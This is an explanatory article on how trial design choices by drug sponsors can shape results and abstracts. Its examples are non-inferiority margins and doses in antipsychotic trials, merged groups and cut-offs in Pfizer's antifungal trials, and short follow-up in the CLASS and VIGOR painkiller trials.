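The trials comparing ziprasidone with risperidone and with amisulpride counted ziprasidone as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the comparator's effect. The researchers measured this as the fall in patients' scores on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a standard rating of schizophrenia symptoms.

Suppose the comparator lowers the score by 20 points. Sixty per cent of 20 is 12, so the new drug can be up to 8 points worse. Statisticians apply this limit to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. If the new drug lowers the score by 16 points, it is 4 points worse on average, and the interval might run from 7.5 points worse to 0.5 points worse. The drug passes because 7.5 is less than 8, but it would fail with a margin of 4 points. Even the favourable end of the interval is 0.5 points worse, so the same data also show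 that the new drug is worse than the comparator.

The 60% is more lenient than it looks, because patients on placebo improve too. In earlier placebo-controlled trials, second-generation antipsychotics beat placebo by only about 10 points on this scale. If patients improve by 20 points on the comparator and would have improved by 10 on placebo, a drug that achieves 12 is only 2 points better than placebo. It keeps 60% of the total improvement but only 20% of the comparator's advantage over placebo. This is only a rough illustration, because improvement on placebo varies between trials.

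Too low a dose of the comparator makes the test even easier to pass. If patients on the low dose improve by 15 points instead of 20, patients on the new drug need to improve by only 9, which is less than patients on placebo improve in this example.

A wide margin also saves money because the trial needs fewer patients. If two drugs are equally effective and the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial with a margin of 8 points needs about 100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing, while one with a margin of 4 points needs about 400. Heres and colleagues call the 60% threshold "hardly acceptable" and want experts to agree on how to set margins, since comparable trials were using different ones.

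### How often these trials succeed

In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) took a random half of the trials published in 2011 across all of medicine and kept the 319 that directly compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. Companies had funded 182 of them. Of the 57 company-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design, 55 (96%) had a favourable result. Such trials can fail, as when Pfizer's antifungal drug voriconazole missed its margin.

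Both the design and the sponsor contribute to the advantage. The totals work out to favourable results in roughly 76% of company-funded superiority trials and 60% of other superiority trials. Among non-inferiority and equivalence trials without company funding, 20 of 28 (71%) had favourable results. When Flacco and colleagues analysed both factors together, company funding multiplied the odds of a favourable result by 2.8, and a non-inferiority or equivalence design multiplied them by 3.2. Companies also chose those designs more often than non-profit funders did.

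The researchers could not tell how much of the companies' advantage came from better drugs, easier comparisons or unpublished failures. A trial funded jointly by two rivals to compare their products would be harder to bias, but only three of the 319 trials were funded this way.

The gap between sponsors in non-inferiority trials may not be general, however. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) went back to their own collection of 175 comparisons, published from 1993 to 2009, in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*. The new treatment did well in 83% of them, with no important difference by funder. Such a high rate across funders suggests that the design itself accounts for much of the success. A company can still raise its chances by choosing a non-inferiority trial when doctors need to know which drug is better.

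### Do the choices change the measured effect?

Heres and colleagues write that their analysis is speculative, that most of the problems were subtle, and that nobody has proved that any of them changed a result. Proving that would require repeating the same trial without the suspect feature. Another weakness is that the two researchers who looked for sources of bias knew who had paid for each trial. They also searched only for features that could have helped the sponsor, so they may have missed features that hurt it.

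A later study gives reason to doubt that the dose and the sponsor mattered much for efficacy. In *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), Stefan Leucht, who had worked on the 2006 paper, and his colleagues pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. Companies were the main sponsors of 49 of the trials. The researchers ignored the abstracts' claims and took the change in total PANSS score from each trial where they could.

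Olanzapine outperformed risperidone by 1.9 points, a difference of doubtful importance to patients. Leaving out the company-sponsored trials did not change the main results. The team also used metaregression to test whether features of the trials, such as dose and sponsorship, predicted their results. They found no significant effect of dose for any pair of drugs, and an effect of sponsorship for only one pair. In two trials sponsored by aripiprazole's maker, aripiprazole did 5 points worse than olanzapine.

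The two studies are fairly consistent if the sponsors' advantage lay mainly in the abstracts. Heres and colleagues rated the abstracts, which are what a hurried doctor would read, while Leucht and colleagues measured an outcome that the sponsors could not choose afterwards. The near-ties in the Lilly and Janssen trials also suggest this, so selective emphasis is a better-supported explanation than unfair doses for why 27 of 30 abstracts favored the sponsor's drug.

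But the meta-analysis can't show that the doses didn't bias the comparisons. Metaregression treats each trial as a single data point, and the team describe its statistical power as "especially weak". Pooling can also hide opposing biases. If Lilly's trials overstate olanzapine by two points and Janssen's overstate risperidone by two, the average will look about right. The analysis covered only efficacy, and too high a dose of risperidone would probably show up first as movement problems. The researchers also excluded unblinded trials, because they had found earlier that those tended to favour the sponsor.

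Clozapine and risperidone were the only pair for which sponsorship did matter. It shifted the result by about 6.3 points in the expected direction, more than half of the usual gap between drug and placebo. *A Double-Blind Comparative Study of Clozapine and Risperidone* stood out from the other trials. Clozapine's maker sponsored it, and 273 patients took one of the two drugs for 12 weeks. Heres and colleagues had already listed it among the trials with problematic doses of risperidone.

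Clozapine provides the best evidence that dose affects the outcome. Overall it was no better than risperidone, which surprised Leucht and colleagues because it had clearly beaten the older antipsychotics. They think the most likely reason is that most trials gave too little clozapine. Five used less than about 210 mg a day, while two of the trials that had established its superiority averaged 523 and 600 mg. In the two trials against risperidone that averaged more than 400 mg, clozapine won by 6.6 points, though they had only 335 patients between them. It did not beat olanzapine at those doses. The same paper found no general effect of dose. The most likely explanation for both findings is that moderate differences in dose have small effects on symptoms, while giving a third or half of an effective dose can hide a drug's advantage.

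### The dose dispute in CATIE

A publicly funded trial also failed to settle the matter, which suggests that commercial interest was not the whole problem. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). Its first phase assigned 1,493 people with chronic schizophrenia to olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or an older drug, perphenazine, and followed them for up to 18 months.

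Johnsen and Jørgensen's (2008) review, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, reports that patients stayed on olanzapine longer than on quetiapine or risperidone, but that the five drugs did not differ on the PANSS. Critics objected that olanzapine had an unfair advantage in dose.

MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* argues that the CATIE trial gave olanzapine at a relatively higher dose than the other drugs. The average dose of olanzapine was 20.1 mg a day. By the usual conversions, equivalent doses would have been 6 mg of risperidone, 800 mg of quetiapine and 160 mg of ziprasidone. Patients took 3.9, 543.4 and 112.8 mg, which is 30 to 35% less. The psychiatrist who wrote the article had received research money from the makers of all four drugs, so his ties don't obviously bias him towards any of them.

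Johnsen and Jørgensen instead give the doses as multiples of the defined daily dose, the World Health Organization's standard amount for each drug. The figures were 2.01 for olanzapine, 1.41 for ziprasidone, 1.36 for quetiapine and 0.78 for risperidone. Olanzapine again had the highest dose, but quetiapine and ziprasidone patients were also getting more than the standard amount, so whether those drugs were "underdosed" depends on the conversion. Risperidone is a particular problem for the critics, because its average dose of 3.9 mg is almost exactly the 4 mg that Heres and colleagues call advisable, and the olanzapine patients were taking about the 20 mg that they call most effective. A trial that gives each drug at its own best dose may fail a test of equivalent doses, and vice versa.

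The letter *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy* raises a second objection. Changing drugs can upset a fairly stable patient, and 51% of the people on olanzapine did not have to give up a previous antipsychotic, compared with 45% on risperidone, 35% on quetiapine and 30% on ziprasidone. The letter reports a correlation above 0.95 between these rates and how many patients stopped treatment within eight weeks. With only four drugs, a correlation that high barely reaches the usual threshold for significance, and olanzapine could have kept more patients for other reasons. But the same objection applies to the company trials, since a drug's popularity before a trial can affect its results. Removing the commercial sponsor took away the motive to favour one drug, but the researchers' choices of doses and patients could still favour one.

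## Weak comparators and cut-off values in Pfizer's antifungal trials

The makers of antipsychotics could defend most of the doses they chose, but some of the comparators in trials of Pfizer's antifungal drugs are harder to justify.

Chemotherapy can leave cancer patients with neutropenia, a severe shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, and a fungal infection can then kill them. Doctors give antifungal drugs to prevent such infections, or when a fever persists despite antibiotics. Amphotericin B, the long-established drug, is effective but can damage the kidneys and cause chills or breathlessness during infusion. Pfizer makes two newer drugs, fluconazole and voriconazole.

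### Oral treatment and merged groups

In the 1990s Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, tried to pool the trials that compared fluconazole with amphotericin B. They first decided against pooling them because they thought the trials were biased in favour of fluconazole, as they explained in *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (Johansen and Gøtzsche, 1999) did report pooled results, and described what was wrong with the trials.

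One problem was that the comparator for 79% of the patients was oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly and which was not an established treatment. In placebo-controlled trials of amphotericin B, 86% of the patients were in trials that gave it intravenously. There may have been a practical reason for using the oral form, since a daily infusion of a toxic drug is a heavy burden for someone who may never get an infection. But a trial against the oral form doesn't show whether fluconazole is as good as the infusion.

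The other problem was in three large trials, which included 43% of the patients. Each trial had one group on fluconazole, one on amphotericin B and one on nystatin, another old antifungal. The trial reports combined the results for amphotericin B and nystatin into a single "polyene" group, named after the chemical family of both drugs. Nystatin doesn't work against these infections, and in three other trials it did no better than placebo. Two of the three reports described it as a poor drug in their discussion sections.

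In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients take each drug, and 10 get a fungal infection on amphotericin B, 15 on fluconazole and 30 on nystatin. Fluconazole is worse than amphotericin B, with a risk ratio of 1.5. If the amphotericin B and nystatin groups are merged, they have 40 infections among 200 patients, or 20%, and the risk ratio for fluconazole against the merged group is 0.75. Fluconazole then appears to prevent a quarter of infections, even though the data are accurate.

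Readers can't separate the merged results. Forty infections among 200 patients could mean 10 on one drug and 30 on the other, or 20 on each. If there were 20 on each, fluconazole would have beaten both. Johansen and Gøtzsche therefore asked for the separate results, but neither the researchers nor Pfizer supplied them. Of the 11 researchers who replied, two said that the manufacturer had the data, and two had lost access to theirs when they changed jobs. It was also unclear whether some patients appeared in more than one report. Their 2014 update, Cochrane's *Prevention of fungal infections in cancer patients with amphotericin B or fluconazole*, counts two merged trials instead of three, confirms the overlap, and reports that they still had no information from Pfizer.

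According to the *New York Times* article *Drug Research Reports Seen As Often Misleading* (1999), Pfizer had helped with 12 of the 15 studies through grants, statistical analysis or other support. The company declined to comment to the journal that published the criticism. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that she had no data from the separate trials and couldn't say why the researchers had designed them that way. None of this establishes who decided to merge the groups. Johansen and Gøtzsche suspected undue influence because seven of nine articles acknowledged Pfizer's support, but the acknowledgements are weak evidence of who made that decision.

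Fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects in the pooled results. This is weak evidence for fluconazole, because most of the comparison patients took amphotericin B by mouth, and it is poorly absorbed that way.

### Two cut-offs in the fever trial

In 2002, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two large trials of Pfizer's next antifungal, voriconazole. Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006) reanalysed both in *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*.

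*Voriconazole Compared with Liposomal Amphotericin B for Empirical Antifungal Therapy* (Walsh, Pappas, Winston and colleagues, 2002) reports the first trial, which Pfizer and a US government research group paid for. The 837 patients had neutropenia and a persistent fever, and most had no documented fungal infection. Half got voriconazole, and half got liposomal amphotericin B, which is wrapped in fat particles and is easier on the kidneys than conventional amphotericin B. This was a strong comparator, so the dispute is about how the researchers counted and described the results.

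A treatment counted as successful only if the patient survived for a week afterwards, had no new fungal infection, recovered from any infection present at the start, stayed on the drug and lost the fever while still neutropenic. Voriconazole succeeded in 26.0% of patients and liposomal amphotericin B in 30.6%. The protocol allowed voriconazole to be up to 10 percentage points worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 10.6 points worse to 1.6 points better, so voriconazole narrowly missed that standard. Jørgensen and colleagues add that voriconazole was significantly worse under the analysis planned in advance, as FDA staff pointed out in a letter to the journal.

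The abstract nonetheless concluded that "Voriconazole is a suitable alternative to amphotericin B preparations". It supported this with two secondary results, new infections and kidney damage, both of which depend on a cut-off.

| Result | Voriconazole (415 patients) | Liposomal amphotericin B (422 patients) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough infections, without early ones | 8 | 21 | 0.02 |
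| Breakthrough infections plus early ones that persisted | 15 | 23 | 0.27 |
| Creatinine above 1.5 times its starting level | 43 | 80 | <0.001 |
| Creatinine above 2 times its starting level | 29 | 32 | Not significant |

A breakthrough infection is one that appears while the patient is taking an antifungal. Walsh and colleagues counted only infections confirmed more than 24 hours after a patient joined the trial, and listed earlier ones separately as infections present at the start. The voriconazole group had 13 of these earlier infections, and treatment failed in 7. The other group had 6, and treatment failed in 2. Adding these failures to the breakthrough infections that Walsh and colleagues counted gives the totals that Jørgensen and colleagues report, 15 for voriconazole and 23 for the other group.

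Jørgensen and colleagues call the 24-hour limit arbitrary. They had not seen such a limit in more than 70 other antifungal trials, and found no support for it in the trial paper's references. In a later trial of another drug, the same lead researcher used 48 hours, again without explanation. The decision to leave out early infections mattered more than the exact limit. The earliest breakthrough infections came after four days of voriconazole and two days of amphotericin B, so a 48-hour limit would probably have made little difference.

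There is a case for leaving out the early infections. A drug can't prevent an infection that the patient already has, and voriconazole can hardly have caused one that doctors confirmed within a day. The split of 13 and 6 was therefore probably bad luck, and some of it makes voriconazole look worse in the count by Jørgensen and colleagues. They reply that a doctor treating an unexplained fever doesn't know which patients are already infected, so the early cases belong in the comparison. They do belong if the question is which drug leaves fewer patients with an infection, but 8 against 21 is a reasonable answer to which drug prevents more new ones. The trial's planners had also intended from the start to look at prevention, and the specialists who classified the infections did not know which drug each patient had taken. The abstract's claim was defensible, but it left out the infections that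 voriconazole failed to cure.

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a rising level is a sign of damage. At a cut-off of 1.5 times the starting level, voriconazole had about half as many cases of kidney damage as amphotericin B. At twice the starting level, which Jørgensen and colleagues describe as the usual definition, the groups were almost equal. By subtraction, 14 patients on voriconazole and 48 on amphotericin B had a rise between the two cut-offs, and this difference accounts for the advantage. The abstract reported a significant difference in kidney damage without giving the cut-off, though the paper's text and table gave both cut-offs.

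Jørgensen and colleagues write that the difference "disappeared completely" at the higher cut-off, which slightly overstates the result. The risk ratio is 0.92, with a rough 95% interval of 0.57 to 1.50, so a substantial benefit or harm is still possible. Voriconazole patients clearly had fewer mild rises in creatinine, but the trial doesn't establish whether they had fewer serious ones.

Any cut-off discards information. A patient whose creatinine rises by 49% counts the same as one with no rise, while a rise of 51% counts as damage. A pass mark in a test of an AI model has the same effect. Researchers can guard against a convenient choice by setting the cut-off in advance and reporting results for several. Walsh and colleagues reported results for two, but their abstract doesn't show this.

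In this trial, doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. Walsh and colleagues argue that this probably hurt Pfizer's drug, voriconazole, because doctors had long experience with its rival, amphotericin B. Doctors withdrew 14 patients on voriconazole for persistent fever but only 2 on amphotericin B, although fevers resolved at about the same speed in both groups. Chance could easily explain why more patients died on voriconazole, a difference the critics remarked on. The paper's survival figures imply 33 deaths on voriconazole and 25 on amphotericin B.

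On the other hand, voriconazole fell short even though the main outcome should have made it easier to pass. More than 90% of patients in each group survived, avoided a new infection and stayed on their drug, but only about a third had their fever resolve in time, so the results depended largely on fever. Since so few patients had a documented fungal infection, the drugs may have had little effect on most of the fevers. An outcome like that tends to make two drugs look alike, which helps a new drug in a non-inferiority trial.

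### Seventy-seven days against ten

The results of the second trial, *Voriconazole versus amphotericin B for primary therapy of invasive aspergillosis* (2002), clearly favoured Pfizer's drug, voriconazole. The patients had definite or probable invasive aspergillosis, a mould infection that often kills people with weak immune systems. After 12 weeks, treatment had succeeded in 52.8% of the 144 patients who started on voriconazole and 31.6% of the 133 who started on amphotericin B. Survival was 70.8% in the voriconazole group and 57.9% in the amphotericin B group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.88.

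This time the comparator was amphotericin B deoxycholate, the older and more toxic form. Jørgensen and colleagues object that the protocol planned for 84 days of treatment but did not require the medicines that can reduce reactions to the infusion, or the fluids and salts that can protect the kidneys. Patients took voriconazole for 77 days on average and amphotericin B for only 10. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the trial "precludes a meaningful comparison".

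The 10 days count only treatment with the first drug. Patients were still treated during the rest of the 12 weeks, because the protocol let doctors switch them to any other licensed antifungal if the first drug failed or they couldn't tolerate it. Patterson, Boucher and colleagues (2005) examined these switches in *Strategy of following voriconazole versus amphotericin B therapy with other licensed antifungal therapy*. Most of these researchers had worked on the original trial. Their paper answers the objection but isn't a direct reply, because it came out two months before the criticism.

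They found that 107 of the 133 amphotericin B patients (80%) switched, compared with 52 of the 144 on voriconazole (36%). The most common second treatment was a lipid form of amphotericin B, such as the liposomal drug from the fever trial. On this view, the trial compared two strategies, starting with voriconazole or starting with the old standard and changing when necessary, and the first saved more lives.

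Switching drugs did not help many patients. Of those who stopped amphotericin B because it wasn't working, only 19% responded well to the next drug, compared with 38% of those who stopped because they couldn't tolerate it. Lipid amphotericin B succeeded in 14 of 47 patients who had started on the older form. But patients did not switch at random, and people whose first treatment has failed are sicker than people starting treatment, so these figures can't show how well lipid amphotericin B would have worked as the first treatment.

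They also don't fully answer the objection about side effects. Patterson and colleagues report that 70% of the switches from amphotericin B were for intolerance or a poor response, but this figure doesn't show how many were for intolerance alone. If many patients stopped because of reactions that fluids and other medicines would have prevented, the trial's design helped to cause the switching. Some doctors may have taken these precautions anyway, but the criticism is that the protocol didn't require them, so it is unclear how many patients went without.

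Jørgensen and colleagues sent questions to the lead researchers of both trials, who declined or were unable to answer and referred them to Pfizer. Pfizer responded this time, but the critics don't describe its answer.

The critics have sometimes overstated their case. In the lay summary of their updated 2014 Cochrane review, *Is voriconazole better than amphotericin B or fluconazole*, they describe the comparator in the aspergillosis trial as liposomal amphotericin B at a "substandard dose". The trial used the deoxycholate form, at 1 to 1.5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. In the scientific abstract, they name the right form and criticize the missing precautions instead of the dose.

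The same group wrote most of this criticism, but not all of it. The German drug bulletin *Der Arzneimittelbrief* accepted that voriconazole had done better against aspergillosis, but wanted further randomised trials to confirm this under comparable conditions, such as similar lengths of treatment.

### How later papers cited the trials

By November 2005, other articles had cited the fever trial 192 times and the aspergillosis trial 344 times. Jørgensen and colleagues randomly sampled 25 of the articles citing each trial and excluded those that cited it only for minor points. This left 15 for the fever trial and 18 for the aspergillosis trial.

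None of the 18 criticised the design of the aspergillosis trial. One mentioned concerns about the differing lengths of treatment, but said that most clinicians had welcomed the finding that voriconazole was superior. Eleven of the 18 had at least one author with a tie to Pfizer or to the trials.

Seven of the 15 articles in the fever trial's sample noted that the trial had not shown non-inferiority, and five accepted its main conclusion. Jørgensen and colleagues write of both samples that later papers "mostly uncritically propagated" the conclusions, which describes the aspergillosis sample much better than this one. The description fits the fever trial's secondary results better. Six articles repeated that voriconazole led to fewer breakthrough infections, two repeated that it caused less kidney damage, and only one noted that the groups were similar when the cut-off was a doubling of creatinine.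 Only one cited the confidence interval that the FDA staff had published.

*Antifungal prophylaxis in chemotherapy-associated neutropenia*, a later hospital study, illustrates how this happens. Its introduction calls voriconazole a safe and effective alternative in patients with neutropenia and fever. It repeats the results on breakthrough infections and kidney damage with the P values from the abstract, but omits the cut-offs. It also mentions that the FDA had not approved voriconazole for these patients.

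The journal corrected the fever trial's paper, *Voriconazole Compared with Liposomal Amphotericin B*, in February 2007, five years after publication, to add that lead researcher Walsh had received consulting fees from Pfizer in 2001.

### Can a flawed comparison still back a good drug?

A drug can work even if some of its trials used a weak comparator, and fluconazole is probably an example. Other trials compared antifungals with a placebo or no treatment, so their results didn't depend on how a rival drug was given. Gøtzsche and Johansen, the critics of the merged trials, reviewed these trials. According to a summary by the medical reference service Skyscape, their review found that fluconazole and amphotericin B reduced deaths from fungal infection about equally, with risk ratios of 0.42 and 0.45, though the evidence was of limited quality.

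*Antifungal Therapy in Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant Recipients* describes a direct comparison that supports the same conclusion, a trial in 317 patients with neutropenia and persistent fever. Treatment succeeded in 68% of patients on fluconazole and 67% of those on amphotericin B, but drug-related side effects occurred in 13% of the fluconazole group and 81% of the amphotericin B group. Cochrane's reviewers still prefer amphotericin B, because it is cheaper and because they consider its intravenous form the only antifungal with a proven effect on mortality. They also point out that trials often gave it without the precautions that reduce its side effects, so the difference in side effects may be larger than it needs to be.

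Voriconazole is a harder case. The survival figures imply that 56 of the 133 patients who started on amphotericin B died, compared with 42 of the 144 who started on voriconazole. At voriconazole's death rate, about 39 of the 133 would have died. If the missing precautions explain the whole difference, they must have caused about 17 deaths. That seems a lot to attribute to a lack of fluids and premedication when four in five patients moved to another treatment anyway. But if the true hazard ratio is near the weak end of its interval, 0.88, the missing precautions would need to account for far fewer deaths.

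Voriconazole is probably a good treatment for aspergillosis, and the trial probably exaggerates its advantage by an unknown amount. The trial still shows that starting with voriconazole was better than starting with the older form of amphotericin B as those hospitals gave it, but it can't show that voriconazole is better than liposomal amphotericin B, which narrowly outperformed it in the fever trial. As of 2014, Cochrane had found no trial in aspergillosis that compared voriconazole with amphotericin B under the best conditions.

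Regulators and guideline writers treated voriconazole's two uses differently. Deresinski (2002), in *Clinical Trials*, a commentary for doctors, reports that advisers had recommended FDA approval for aspergillosis, largely on the pooled results of a European and an American trial. The FDA did not approve the drug for persistent fever, according to Wiki Journal Club's *Voriconazole vs. amphotericin B for neutropenic fever*. The same page cites a 2010 guideline from American infectious disease specialists, which found no clear evidence that voriconazole, amphotericin and two other drugs differed in efficacy in such patients. A 2016 American cancer guideline listed voriconazole as an option for those at high risk of a mould infection.

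Voriconazole became the usual first choice for aspergillosis. *Invasive pulmonary aspergillosis, part 2*, a 2008 treatment review, recommended it for most patients. It then became the comparator for posaconazole. The NHS's summary of *Posaconazole versus voriconazole for primary treatment of invasive aspergillosis* describes a blinded trial in 575 patients, in which 15% of those on posaconazole and 21% of those on voriconazole died within 42 days. The trial found posaconazole non-inferior. The strength of that evidence depends on how good voriconazole is, so any exaggeration in the 2002 trial also affects the case for posaconazole.

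## Length of follow-up in the celecoxib and rofecoxib trials

In the aspergillosis trial, patients took one drug for 77 days and the other for 10. A sponsor can also influence a result by choosing when researchers stop counting events. Two large trials of arthritis painkillers, both published in 2000, show how much that choice can matter.

Many people with arthritis take non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, diclofenac and naproxen, for years. These drugs block both forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX). Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's lining and can cause ulcers, which may bleed, perforate the stomach wall or obstruct the stomach's outlet. Companies developed celecoxib (Celebrex) and rofecoxib (Vioxx) to block mainly COX-2, hoping they would relieve pain equally well and cause fewer ulcers.

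A painkiller that caused fewer ulcers had a large potential benefit. Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, in *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*, cite an estimate that ulcer complications from NSAIDs put 107,000 Americans in hospital and kill 16,500 each year.

### The first six months of CLASS

Silverstein and colleagues reported the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) in *JAMA* in September 2000. Pharmacia, celecoxib's manufacturer, paid for the trial. The FDA had already approved the drug, but its label carried the usual warning about stomach damage. The FDA's medical officer wrote that the company mainly wanted to change that warning (Witter, 2000, *Celebrex Capsules (Celecoxib) NDA 20-998/S-009 Medical Officer Review*).

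Of the patients who took at least one dose, 3,987 received 400 mg of celecoxib twice a day, 1,985 received 800 mg of ibuprofen three times a day, and 1,996 received 75 mg of diclofenac twice a day. The celecoxib dose was two to four times the approved maximum, while the other doses were standard. The high dose worked against the sponsor because it was more likely to reveal celecoxib's side effects.

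CLASS combined two protocols, one comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen and the other with diclofenac. *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) gives the maximum follow-up as 15 months for the first and 12 months for the second. Six months was only the minimum length under the original plan. The trial was to continue until every patient had had the chance to stay for at least 26 weeks and enough ulcer complications had occurred, either 20 in each protocol or 45 in total.

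In July 1999 the company extended the ibuprofen protocol by up to three months to reach its target. By late November doctors had identified 40 complications, but new ones had almost stopped appearing. The company ended the trial after consulting its safety board and the FDA. The decision was reasonable, and by then most of the remaining patients had taken their drug for at least nine months.

Silverstein and colleagues reported only the first six months. The rates in the table below for periods after six months are calculated from Witter's figures for events and exposure. The counts leave out a few complications that occurred too soon after the first dose or too long after the last one.

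| Period | Celecoxib: complications | Per 100 patient-years | Ibuprofen or diclofenac: complications | Per 100 patient-years | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 0.76 | 20 | 1.45 | 0.09 |
| After six months | 6 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.12 | – |
| Whole study | 17 | 0.73 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

In the first six months, patients on celecoxib had complications at about half the rate of patients on the older drugs. Over the whole study the ratio was 0.77, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The advantage faded because complications nearly stopped among patients on the older drugs, while the rate on celecoxib hardly changed.

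According to Jüni and colleagues, the FDA had worried that blocking COX-2 might interfere with ulcer healing and so cause more complications in the long run. The steady complication rate on celecoxib gives little support to that fear. But the fear was a reason to want the longer results, and another is that patients take these drugs for years.

A stricter definition of bleeding, which the planners had also set in advance, made celecoxib look worse. Using that definition, Witter counted 17 complications on celecoxib, 5 on diclofenac and 9 on ibuprofen over the whole study. Every celecoxib case met the stricter definition, but only half of the diclofenac cases did. The numbers are small, and Jüni and colleagues describe the trend in favour of diclofenac as non-significant.

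### The argument about dropouts

The company argued that complications were missing from the comparison groups because ibuprofen and diclofenac had caused the patients with the most sensitive stomachs to drop out during the first six months. It said the remaining patients were less prone to complications, so the later results made the older drugs look safer than they were. Statisticians call this depletion of susceptible patients.

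The complication rate on the older drugs probably did fall after six months. If it had been constant, the chance that at most one of the 21 complications on those drugs would occur after six months would have been about 1 in 1,300. All nine of the diclofenac complications in the first six months occurred in the first 100 days, which suggests that the most vulnerable patients have complications early.

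It is less clear that unequal dropout was the cause. In the first six months, 427 patients on the older drugs stopped treatment because of stomach or bowel symptoms, compared with 345 on celecoxib. At the earlier rate, patients on the older drugs would have had about 12 complications in the remaining months, but they had one. If the 82 extra dropouts account for the other 11, 13% of them would have had a serious complication within a few months, in a trial where fewer than 1% of patients had one. Unequal dropout is a more plausible explanation if the patients who stopped taking the older drugs were mostly people whose stomachs could not tolerate NSAIDs, and those who stopped taking celecoxib were not.

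Jüni and colleagues reject the company's explanation. They point out that patients left gradually, with no jump after six months, and that withdrawal rates in the different groups stayed roughly constant. They also found no robust evidence that patients with stomach symptoms were more likely to have a complication later. Over the whole study, 65% of patients on ibuprofen withdrew, compared with 55% on celecoxib and 53% on diclofenac, so the company's argument is weaker for diclofenac. However, more patients left because of side effects on diclofenac (27%) than on celecoxib (23%).

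Even if the company was right about dropouts, that doesn't justify reporting only six months of results. By then 43% of the patients had withdrawn, so dropouts affected the early results too. A doctor would also want to know that patients who have taken ibuprofen for six months without trouble seem to have few complications afterwards. The company could have published both analyses with its explanation. It gave all of this to the FDA, which received the full data in June 2000, three months before the *JAMA* paper appeared.

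### From a short follow-up to a misleading report

Reporting a trial's first six months is a design choice that can be defensible if readers know about the rest. But the CLASS paper described the six-month period as if it were the whole planned study. Its flow chart lists 2,376 celecoxib patients under "Completed Study", but Witter's review shows that these patients had completed six months and that only 1,779 completed the study. The methods section also describes complications "within the 6-month treatment period" as the end point "specified by the protocol a priori", whereas Witter records the separate six-month analysis as a modification by the sponsor.

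The paper gives the trial's dates as September 1998 to March 2000 and mentions clinic visits every 13 weeks after week 26. A careful reader might have wondered what happened at those visits, but could not have learned that the advantage had shrunk.

The paper's favourable conclusion depended on a broader outcome as well as the short follow-up. Jüni and colleagues report that the primary outcome was ulcer complications alone, and that the protocol required celecoxib to differ significantly from the older drugs combined and from each one separately. Celecoxib missed that standard even at six months. The conclusion relied on adding ulcers that caused symptoms but no complications, which gave 30 cases on celecoxib and 49 on the older drugs (P = 0.02). Study 329 of paroxetine is a fuller example of researchers changing outcomes.

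The paper also highlighted patients not taking aspirin. At six months, those on celecoxib had significantly fewer complications than those on the comparison drugs (5 against 14). Silverstein and colleagues call this analysis prespecified, but Witter writes that aspirin use was not a prospectively defined endpoint. Over the whole study, the difference in these patients was no longer significant (P = 0.185), though celecoxib still did better when compared with ibuprofen alone.

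The trial's defenders replied to Jüni and colleagues that the protocol had not changed after the fact, that the paper had acknowledged missing its primary outcome, and that the longer results were not substantially different. Their reply about the primary outcome has some merit, because Silverstein and colleagues write that the rates of ulcer complications did not differ. The claim about the longer results is harder to accept, because the ratio moved from 0.53 to 0.77. Presenting part of a trial as the whole is misreporting, though not fabrication, since no one disputes the individual events.

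The six-month version spread widely. Jüni and colleagues report that buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints, and that 169 articles had cited the paper by 2002. Most of the 58 doctors at a workshop in Switzerland had not realised anything was wrong with it. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)* still describes CLASS as a "6-month" trial. Celecoxib's sales rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001, though a new drug's sales can rise for many reasons.

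### Heart attacks in the rofecoxib trial

Merck, rofecoxib's manufacturer, ran a similar trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). It compared rofecoxib with naproxen in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Jüni and colleagues, who strongly criticized CLASS, accept that VIGOR found an unequivocal benefit for the stomach.

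But patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks. *Expression of Concern*, published later by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), reports that the data behind the original paper contained 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 4.25. The original paper gave only percentages and presented the difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen. This was arithmetically correct, since 4 is 76% fewer than 17.

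Naproxen could plausibly protect the heart. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make a substance that helps them stick together. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1, and naproxen blocks it too. But there was an equally plausible reason to suspect rofecoxib. Blocking COX-2 reduces prostacyclin, a substance in blood vessels that counteracts clotting, while leaving platelets free to clot. Silverstein and colleagues had discussed this possible danger of COX-2 drugs in the CLASS paper two months earlier, though they found no sign of it in their data.

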